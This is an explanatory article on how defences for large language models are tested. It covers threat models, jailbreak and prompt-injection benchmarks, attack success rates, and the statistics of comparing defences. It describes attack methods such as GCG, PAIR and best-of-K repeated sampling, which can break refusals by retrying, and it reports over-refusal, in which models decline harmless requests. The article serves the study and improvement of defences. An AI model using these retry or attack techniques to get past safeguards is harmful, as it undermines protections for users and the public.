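# How faulty evaluation misjudges defences for large language models

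## How defences for language models are tested

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as an inbox, a browser or a bank account, so that it can carry out tasks. A model that can explain a chemistry exercise may also be able to explain how to make a poison, and an agent that can pay a bill can pay the wrong person. Developers and researchers therefore build defences, which are measures meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. They test a defence by attacking it under controlled conditions and counting how often the attack succeeds. They use this count, which can be wrong, to decide which defences to deploy and which lines of research to continue.

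Most of this testing concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, defines it as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. The user is often the victim. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, attribute this weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

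### The kinds of defence

In safety training, developers continue the model's training with examples and human ratings until it refuses harmful requests, and they often add known attacks to the examples. The company running the service can also put instructions before every conversation about what the model should refuse or which material it should distrust. Filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that check incoming requests or outgoing responses and block what they classify as harmful. For agents, engineers can also limit what the model can do, for instance by restricting its ability to post to the internet or edit files, so that a hijacked agent causes little damage.

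Open-weight models need different safeguards because anyone can download such a model, alter its numerical parameters (weights), and run it without the filter or the protective prompt. Developers of these models try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or to remove it from the model afterwards in a way that further training does not easily undo.

Companies increasingly use several of these measures together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes systems that combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors, because one layer may stop an attack that another misses. This complicates testing a little, since an attack on the whole system yields one number for all the layers together, and a useless layer can seem effective because a strong one blocked the attacks.

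### One test from start to finish

Suppose a team has built a filter for a chatbot and wants to know whether it helps. (The team and all its numbers are invented.) Before testing it with attacks, the team needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. NIST classifies attackers by access, since some can only send queries, others control documents that the model will read, and others can modify the model's parameters. It also classifies them by knowledge, from those who know everything about the system, including its weights, to those who know almost nothing. The team chooses an ordinary user of the chat service who wants help with crimes, cannot see the weights, does not know that there is a filter, and makes one attempt per request.

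The team then collects 100 harmful requests, each with a different goal, and rewrites each one using an attack from earlier research that worked well on unprotected models. It sends each rewritten request to the defended chatbot. Some of the responses are refusals, some are the filter's standard message, and some look like answers.

Somebody has to decide which of the answers count. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive, so the usual judge is another language model. It receives each response, typically together with the original request, and marks the response harmful or harmless. In this test the judge marks 12 responses as harmful, and the attack success rate is

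$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{12}{100} = 12\%.$$

A lower rate is better for the defence, but 12% means little without a baseline. The team therefore switches the filter off and sends the same 100 rewritten requests again. The judge marks 58 of the responses as harmful, so the fall from 58% to 12% is the evidence for the filter.

Every result of this kind has five ingredients, which *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, lists as the model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge. The review points out that changing any one of them changes the security question. Its own experiments repeat a test of about the same size as the invented one many times, using 100 harmful requests, 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and three judges. Not every combination was possible, because some methods need access that some models do not give, so the experiments covered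 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence, including runs without an attack or a defence. The invented 12% is the result for one such combination.

A filter that blocked every message would score a perfect 0% on the tests so far, but Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *XSTest* that a model refusing every prompt would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". The team therefore also sends the chatbot 200 harmless requests, many of which sound alarming. It refuses 6 without the filter and 14 with it, so over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) rises from 3% to 7%. Finally, the team gives the chatbot 100 ordinary tasks, such as correcting code or summarising a report. It completes 81 without the filter and 80 with it.

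On these figures, the filter appears worth using, because it stops most of the attacks and causes four extra refusals per hundred harmless requests.

One reason for caution is that the team used a static attack, a fixed method from earlier work that did not change in response to the filter. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the method for the particular defence under test, after studying how it works or watching what it blocks. The difference matters because, in the words of Debenedetti and colleagues, it is "extremely easy to build non-robust defenses that thwart any specific attack". The static attack fitted the team's threat model, in which they assumed a user who does not know about the filter and tries once. A real user who sees a request blocked will probably try another wording.

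### Four common test sets

Teams usually take at least some of their requests from public sets, four of which appear repeatedly in work on defences.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the 510 harmful behaviours in *HarmBench* after reviewing the usage policies of four AI companies. Of these behaviours, 400 use only text and the rest involve images. They also set one procedure for running any attack against any model. They built the benchmark partly because earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different set-ups, so nobody could rank the attacks.

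StrongREJECT is smaller, with 313 forbidden requests, and its main contribution is a judge that gives refusals zero and scores every other response on how specific and convincing it is. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticise the many tests that count an attack as successful whenever the model fails to refuse, even if the response is incoherent or useless.

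AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection. It simulates four settings (office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking) with 97 tasks that a user might set and 27 goals that an attacker might have, such as obtaining a security code. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated inbox or bank account to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved. They don't use a language model as the judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. AgentDojo also records how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, so it measures usefulness as well as security. In the original experiments, attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding an injection detector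 lowered the figure to 8%.

AgentDojo is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs on 13 models from six providers. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it to measure attack success and task completion for a guard model that checks an agent's actions before they take effect.

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, measures over-refusal with 250 harmless requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones. It also includes 200 harmful requests, so that a model cannot do well by agreeing to everything. When asked where to buy a can of coke, one of the harmless requests, an early version of Meta's Llama 2 treated it as a question about illegal drugs and declined to answer.

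### Noise, bias and two wrong verdicts

The invented team uses its 12% figure to estimate how often the kind of attackers it has in mind would get real help from the defended chatbot, which it cannot observe directly. The estimate can be wrong for two reasons, which call for different remedies.

If the team repeats the test with 100 new requests of the same sort, the judge might mark 9 responses as harmful this time, or 16. The new requests may be slightly easier or harder to refuse, and a chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request later. This random error is called noise. It is about as likely to raise the result as to lower it, and it shrinks as the test grows. With 10,000 requests in each run, two runs would rarely differ by as much as one percentage point.

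Bias is systematic error, and a larger test does not remove it. Suppose the judge tends to mark any long, technical-sounding response as harmful, and an expert who reads the 12 marked responses finds that 8 of them would help nobody. If the judge missed nothing among the other 88, the true figure is 4%. In the same test on 10,000 requests, the judge would mark about 1,200 responses, about 800 of them wrongly. The team's estimate would be very precise, but it would still be about 12%, three times the true figure. The attack can also introduce bias. If an attacker who had studied the filter could succeed on 50 of the 100 requests, rewriting more requests with the old attack would not reveal it.

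Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same distinction in social science terms. They treat sampling variation as a problem of reliability, and bias and systematic mismeasurement as problems of validity, and they worry mainly about validity. That priority makes practical sense because the error bars that careful researchers report with an attack success rate normally describe only the noise. A badly biased result can therefore have narrow error bars and look more trustworthy than the results around it.

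Either sort of error can lead a team to credit a defence that does not work or to dismiss one that does. The first would happen if the invented filter had merely learned to recognise the wording that the old attack produces. The rate would fall from 58% to 12% and the company would install the filter, but the first person to rephrase the attack would find the chatbot about as open as before. For the second, suppose a rival filter scores 5% on the same test and the company chooses it. If 11 of the 12 successful attacks counted against the first filter were the judge's mistakes, and all 5 counted against the rival were real, the company has rejected the better filter.

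The second mistake is probably harder to discover. Users and attackers probe a deployed defence every day and have a fair chance of finding its failures, but hardly anyone has a reason to re-examine a defence that lost a comparison.

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues report sources of noise or bias at all three stages of the test: the set of requests, the algorithm that carries out the attack, and the production and judging of responses. Together, they argue, these can at times make it "impossible to evaluate and compare attacks and defenses fairly", and so slow down research on safer models. The second claim may not follow from the first, because the field could still find out, by slower routes, which defences hold up even if unfair comparisons were common. Beyer and colleagues concede that other branches of machine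 learning have advanced quickly with flawed measures.

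## What an attack success rate measures and when two rates can be compared

The unfair comparisons that worry Beyer and colleagues often look fair. If attacks succeed 12% of the time against one filter and 5% of the time against another, concluding that the second filter is better means making a claim about requests and attackers that neither test included. Chouldechova and colleagues examine what that inference requires, using an analogy from medicine. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, doctors want to draw a conclusion about future patients. They would dismiss a trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues find that mismatches of this sort are common in jailbreak research.

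### The quantity behind the rate

They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on three choices. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful, as an ideal expert would decide. The distribution of goals describes what attackers ask for and how often. The conditions cover everything about the attacker's situation, such as knowledge, access, resources and the number of attempts. The probability is then

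$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(R, P) = 1 \,\right],$$

where $P$ is a harmful request drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $R$ is the response that the attacker obtains under the stated conditions, and $s$ equals 1 if that response meets the success criteria. A team can only estimate $\alpha$, with a finite set of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a fallible judge in place of $s$.

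Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a sound comparison of two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its own probability accurately. A comparison of two-year with three-year survival fails the first condition however many patients take part. A comparison fails the second if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on the outputs of one defence than on those of the other.

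Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee that two rates can be compared. If a developer trains the second version of a system on the test questions, the test no longer measures what it did for the first version. An identical procedure isn't always necessary, either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where a good evaluation would apply one definition through different procedures in English and French.

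### Average and worst cases

Much of the disagreement about whether a defence is effective comes from the conditions under which attack success is measured. An average-case rate measures how often attackers succeed across the goals and attacks that the defender expects to meet. The worst-case rate is the highest that any attacker allowed by the threat model could reach. A company that wants its model to produce fewer insults and fewer instructions for petty fraud can reasonably work with averages. The average is nearly irrelevant when a single success could help somebody make a biological weapon and attackers tell each other what works.

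The average success rate across a set of attacks can be far below the rate of the most successful one. Hong and colleagues recorded both rates when they ran the same 16 attacks against several commercial models with no extra defence.

| Model | Average over 16 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.0% | 68.0% |
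| GPT-4.1 | 38.9% | 94.0% |

Across the 16 attacks, GPT-5.2's average success rate is about half that of Gemini 3 Flash, but its maximum is slightly higher. With 100 requests per attack, chance could explain a gap of six points. The average is also an odd measure, because no real attacker picks one of 16 methods at random. If Hong and colleagues had added ten attacks that never work, GPT-5.2's average would have dropped from 4.7% to 2.9% without any change in the model.

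The maximum is easier to interpret, but it covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Beyer and colleagues point out that true worst-case robustness would mean that no input produces a forbidden output. They say most research, including their own, has the more modest aim of finding usable jailbreaks in reasonable time. So if the judge is right, a measured maximum is a lower bound on the worst case. One real success refutes the claim that nobody can break a defence, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt the search for such a success from their criticism because it doesn't depend on a rate.

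A low rate can also have a cause unrelated to safety. In Hong and colleagues' test, Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests. After attacks rewrote the requests, the average fell to 24.8%, because the attacks disguised them so heavily that the model often failed to understand them. A team that looked only at the rate under attack would rank Ministral-8B as safer than GPT-4.1, which answered 12% of the plain requests.

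### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main case comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on decoding settings. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the decoding settings control how the software chooses among them. The most familiar setting is temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Huang and colleagues tried many settings on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. They reported success on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that automatically searches for text to add to a request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

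The figures measure different things. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, and then the model produced one response for the judge. Under the new method, the model produced eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and the judge assessed the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. In effect, a request counted as a success if any of its 392 responses was harmful.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that one response to a certain request is harmful. A response is then harmless with probability $1-p$. If the responses are independent of each other, all $K$ of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^K$, and the probability of at least one harmful response is

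$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ this is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. A model that refuses the request 99 times out of 100 would count as broken in about 98% of such tests.

The 31% is a one-try rate, where success depends on a single response. The 89% is a best-of-K rate, where any success among K responses is enough. Either rate can suit some threat model, but the difference between them can hide any difference between defences. Suppose the invented team from the previous section, whose filter let through 12% of attacks on one try, reads that a rival filter let through 40% in a best-of-50 test. If every request had the same chance of success, the rival's one-try rate would be only about 1%.

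Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses to each request under each setting, to find out how much the decoding settings themselves contributed. They found that most of the attack's apparent power came from repeated attempts. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-try rate stayed at about 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had practically none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-try average, but a small chance of success on each attempt becomes a substantial chance over 49 attempts. The smaller Llama 2 7B Chat showed a clearer rise in the one-try rate.

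Extra attempts may also explain part of the measured success of attacks that look much more sophisticated. A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 attempts per request, while the baseline, the request in its original wording, had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline reached 31% and the best jailbreak 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to the same model 50 times at a temperature of 2.0 and reached 83%, whereas many of the 17 methods had scored below 60%.

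They used a different judge from the original study, so by their own standard readers should give little weight to the five-point difference between 83% and 88%. A temperature of 2.0 is also extreme, and Huang and colleagues stopped at 1.0. The result still gives a useful minimum standard: a jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should beat 50 attempts with no jailbreak. If most of an attack's success comes from repetition, a defence that learns to recognise the attack's characteristic wording may do very little against a user who keeps trying.

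### Other ways of counting

Many papers report a "Top-1" attack success rate, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that the label is used for at least two different quantities. If there are ten reusable attack templates and 100 requests, and each template works on a different ten requests, the rate depends on the definition. Under one definition, a request counts as broken when any template works on it, so the rate is 100%. Under another, the researcher computes a rate for each template and reports the best, which is 10%. Papers often leave the definition ambiguous and omit the calculation from their published code, and readers can rarely correct a mismatch afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

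Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, instead count a jailbreak only if the judge marks it as harmful in every one of K checks. A jailbreak that passes each check with probability $p$ passes all K with probability $p^K$, so one that passes 90% of single checks passes ten in a row only 35% of the time. Moving from one check to ten lowered the rates in their experiments by 12 to 24 percentage points, and they conclude that ordinary rates exaggerate what attacks achieve. But the drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it reflects the judge's inconsistency and is weak evidence about the models. Requiring success every time would also be a strange standard for a defender, since someone who wants dangerous instructions needs to get them only once.

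### What more attempts do to a ranking

Perhaps a best-of-K rate is just a magnified one-try rate, in which case the ranking of two defences would survive the change. It often doesn't, because requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. If request $i$ has probability $p_i$ on each try, the best-of-K rate for $n$ requests is the average of the separate probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

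Which of two defences is better can depend on how many tries an attacker gets. Suppose that with an invented defence A, every request has a 2% chance of success on each try, while with an invented defence B, 10% of requests always succeed and the others never do. After one try, the success rate is 2% for A and 10% for B. A's rate rises to 18% after ten tries and 87% after 100, while B's stays at 10%. A company that blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests might sensibly prefer A, but B is much stronger for a model that attackers can query without limit.

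*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed as the number of tries increased. With one try, an attack that randomly varies the request did worse than an attack that uses a specially trained model. It was ahead by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

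They describe the spread of the $p_i$ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (This $\alpha$ has no connection with the probability in Chouldechova and colleagues' framework.) For large numbers of tries the best-of-K rate is then approximately

$$1 - c\,K^{-\alpha}, \qquad c = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The share of requests that have resisted every attempt shrinks in proportion to $K^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, ten times as many tries leave about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken. The value of $\alpha$ depends mostly on how many requests have a chance close to zero, and a one-try test contains almost no information about that.

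This is useful because 1,000 tries per request are expensive. From 100 tries, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^K$, was off by 12 points on average. Its predictions were nearly always too low because it treats a request that failed all 100 tries as one that can never succeed. A developer who extrapolated this way would think the model considerably safer than it was.

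Published figures for prompt injection show the same unevenness. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, very strong attacks on that model had a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every case had carried the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The lower measured figures suggest that many cases had a chance far below the average and a minority produced most of the early successes.

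Outsiders can do this calculation only where a developer publishes rates for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models current in the spring of 2026. These documents can't be used to rank the companies' defences, because the companies did not report comparable results. Anthropic gave prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at one, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at one and 200 in its tests of coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test with known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

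Even within one company's figures, test conditions can affect the attack success rate more than the defence does. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

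### Testing only the most likely answer

Researchers often set the temperature to zero, a practice called greedy decoding, so that the model almost always gives the same response to the same input. Beyer and colleagues describe this as the dominant set-up in robustness research, and Hong and colleagues also used it in their experiments. Chat services normally keep some randomness, which makes the text more natural and less repetitive.

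Suppose a deployed chatbot refuses a request 95% of the time and answers it 5% of the time. The most likely reply is a refusal, so the greedy test records a refusal every time it is run. In actual use, a user who asks 20 times gets at least one answer with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The chatbot would still get a perfect score on a greedy test containing only such requests.

Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk of a single attempt, because a request that the chatbot answers 60% of the time would probably count as a certain success. Over a varied set of requests, the overestimates and underestimates may roughly cancel, which would fit the flat one-try rates that Chouldechova and colleagues found on the 13B model. Monteuuis and colleagues likewise found that raising the tested model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed rates by up to 18 points in no consistent direction,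 and they conclude that researchers need not report the temperature.

That conclusion seems too generous, because greedy decoding may barely distort an average over single attempts, but it hides the small chances of success that determine how often repeated attempts work. Beyer and colleagues recommend drawing several responses under realistic settings and judging each one separately. A team could then report both the one-try rate and the best-of-K rate from the same experiment.

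### Implementation details and attack budgets

Two teams can use the same attack, model, requests and way of counting successes, and still get different rates because their software differs. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 100 requests from HarmBench, and counted a success if the attack worked at any point in its search. They changed one or two details at a time, including the chat template (the fixed formatting that separates the user's message from the model's reply), the token filter (which discards attack texts that no user could submit) and the numerical precision (the number of bits used to store each weight, which people often reduce to save memory).

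| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's template, strict filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from a widely used version of GCG | 78% |
| Filter that also admits unusual characters | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues regard every row as something a careful researcher might have done. With only 100 requests, differences of a few points could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 77% to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. If a team measured a new defence without a system message and took its undefended baseline from a paper that included one, a defence that did nothing could appear to lower the attack success rate by 30 points.

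Outright mistakes can change the rate as much and be harder to notice. Llama 2 begins each response with an invisible whitespace token. On the 7B version, GCG's success rate was 91% when the researcher's code accounted for this token and 63% when it did not. The token disappears when the software converts the output into readable text, so the researcher would not see it on the screen. This error makes the model look safer than it is. A loose token filter can make a model look less safe than it is, because the rate then includes successes with inputs that no user could send.

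When an attack uses a second language model as an assistant, the choice of assistant is another hidden variable in the success rate. Hong and colleagues tested one such attack on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and changed only the assistant. The rate was 27% with Qwen3-8B itself as the assistant, 42% with GPT-5.2, and 61% with Vicuna-13B, an older and much weaker model that never refused to help. If a request had counted as broken when the attack succeeded with any of the four assistants they tried, the rate would have risen to 88%.

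Most attacks also succeed more often with more computing time or more queries, and researchers usually report only one point on that curve, typically the highest they could reach with the resources they had. Beyer and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should fix either the budget or the success rate and compare the other. They note that GCG usually runs for its full default number of steps, which makes it look inefficient beside newer methods, although it achieves much of its success with far fewer. If one team stops an attack after 50 steps and another lets it run for 500, the first team's defence has an unfair advantage because its test was weaker.

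Equal budgets are hard to define because attackers use several kinds of resource. With default settings, GCG needs about 256,000 runs of the model for each request, plus 500 more computationally intensive runs to calculate how to improve the attack, but only one finished response from the model under attack. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the request, can need up to 60 finished responses. GCG seems to need more computing time, but PAIR seems easier to detect, since a provider might notice 60 similar requests from one account.

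Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 candidate texts succeeds, so that both attacks have an equal number of responses. Yet generating 392 responses of 500 tokens each, the length that Beyer and colleagues assume, takes about 196,000 runs of the model, which is the same order of magnitude as GCG's 256,000. Measured very crudely by computation, the original comparison of 89% with 31% was less uneven than 392 to one. It may therefore have been reasonable for an attacker who owns the hardware and can retry freely, though Huang and colleagues' figures don't show that the model was more vulnerable on any single attempt.

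### Test requests that break no policy

All these comparisons assume that answering the test requests would be wrong. For their study of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered many of them without a jailbreak, and in categories such as adult content the attack success rate for unaltered requests reached 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that this was partly because some of them did not violate the policies. For example, one adult content request asks how the subscription model of adult websites works, and no reasonable reading of the policies forbids an answer.

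They then audited the political activities category, where Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. The policy probably in force at the time banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Answering one of the ten requests would clearly have violated this policy. Seven requests were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

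Most of the difficulty came from the phrasing of the requests, many of which ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, without naming a candidate, a policy or an audience. A model that replies "yes, please give me the details" has produced nothing forbidden, and Llama 3 asked for details like this in three cases. The policy also banned "facilitating" such activities, so general advice falls into the borderline group. Llama 3 refused the only request whose answer would clearly have broken the policy.

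Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 160 requests to obtain their 83% success rate by simple repetition. That figure still works as a baseline for jailbreaks tested on the same requests, but it does not measure the share of all dangerous requests that Llama 2 eventually complies with.

Comparisons between categories have a related weakness. If a model's attack success rate is 80% on political activities and 20% on hate speech, the political requests may simply have been easier. Chouldechova and colleagues note that current practice has no principled way to equalise difficulty. They would accept the comparison if the requests reflected what real users ask in each area, since the two rates would then describe the model's behaviour in use.

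Beyer and colleagues find ambiguous requests in AdvBench, another widely used set, including questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They recommend restricting test sets to content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful, as Souly and colleagues tried to do in StrongREJECT. However, such a set can't show whether a company enforces the more unusual parts of its own policy.

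Invalid requests raise some defences' scores more than others', which favours defences that refuse too much. Suppose that 30 of 100 test requests are harmless questions that sound suspicious. One defence lets through 7 of the 70 harmful requests and answers all 30 harmless ones, so its measured attack success rate is 37%. A cruder defence lets through 21 of the harmful requests but refuses anything that sounds suspicious, including all 30 harmless questions, so its measured rate is 21%. The cruder defence gets the better score, although it lets through three times as many harmful requests.

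## Random error in small tests

Chance affects an attack success rate even when every request is valid and the judge makes no mistakes. The effect is large in this field because the tests are small. According to Beyer and colleagues, the common public sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many papers use only part of a set, such as 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. Few papers report how far their results could vary by chance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse the attack success rate, even counting simple descriptive measures such as precision and recall.

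### The margin around a single rate

Suppose a team draws $n$ requests independently from the kind it cares about, and each attack succeeds with probability $p$. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. From one test to the next, the measured rate varies with a standard deviation of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

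which statisticians call the standard error. Since nobody knows $p$, researchers put the measured rate in its place. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. If many teams ran such tests, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. For the invented team's 12 successes in 100, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 5.6% to 18.4%. Halving its width would take four times as many requests.

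This formula approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. The approximation works badly for small tests and for rates near zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with true rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse at the low rates that a good defence should have. If the true rate is 2%, about 13% of 100-request tests will record no successful attacks, and the formula will then give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%.

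The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the approximation. For $k$ successes, its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ are the rates that satisfy

$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in a test of the same size. The lower limit is therefore a rate so low that $k$ or more successes would be a surprise, and the upper limit a rate so high that $k$ or fewer would be. For 12 successes in 100 the interval is 6.4% to 20.0%. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes in 150, where it runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They mention a uniform prior (an assumption that all rates are equally likely beforehand), but the interval doesn't need one.

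Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they are somewhat wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, which uses a prior. The choice matters little here, since the Wilson interval for 12 in 100 is 7.0% to 19.8%.

These intervals account only for the sources of randomness that the analyst included. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that holds for safety tests, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

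### Telling two defences apart

Suppose that attacks succeed against defence A 10% of the time and against defence B 5% of the time. A team tests each with 100 different requests. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100}} \approx 0.037,$$

so the 95% margin is about 7 points, which is more than the true difference of 5. In roughly one such test in nine, A would do as well as B or better, although it lets through twice as many attacks.

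The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Here it is about 27%, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The number of requests needed for each defence is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2},$$

where 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 10% and 5%, $n$ is about 430.

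Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 100 requests each, B has to finish about 7 points ahead before the team can call it better, so every significant win for B overstates its real advantage.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested defences for open-weight models with 100 jailbreak prompts. One defence makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the responses. With this defence, the attack success rate on IBM's Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 49%. If the defence did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 32% of the time (a p-value of 0.32), so the defence may not have helped. Another defence hides some of the words and has the model fill them in again. With this one, the rate on Granite fell from 56% to 28%, a drop that chance would produce less than once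 in a thousand tests.

The study compares five defences on six models in this way, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. At the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good systems will appear significant. A team that tries many candidate defences and keeps the best has the same problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports significant differences between 14 of 21 pairs of models, with 250 prompts per model and no correction. Chance would account for about one of the 21, so most of the differences are probably real, but readers can't tell which. Correction can matter more when the systems are close. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, re-analyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant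 after correction.

### Testing both defences on the same requests

A team can reduce the number of requests it needs by giving both defences the same ones. In separate tests, one defence may happen to receive the easier requests. On a shared set this luck affects both defences and partly cancels out. What matters then is the requests on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the share of requests that succeed only against A, and $c$ the share that succeed only against B. The difference between the two rates is $b - c$, and its standard error is

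$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the failures of A and B are unrelated, $b$ is 9.5% and $c$ is 4.5%, and the team still needs about 430 requests. If four-fifths of the requests that succeed against B also succeed against A, $b$ is 6%, $c$ is 1%, and the team needs about 210 shared requests. If every request that succeeds against B also succeeds against A, it needs about 150.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis wherever possible, because it requires no extra data once both systems have answered the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the gain for a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of the problems, the smallest difference a test can detect is about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Also averaging each model's scores over many answers to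 every problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

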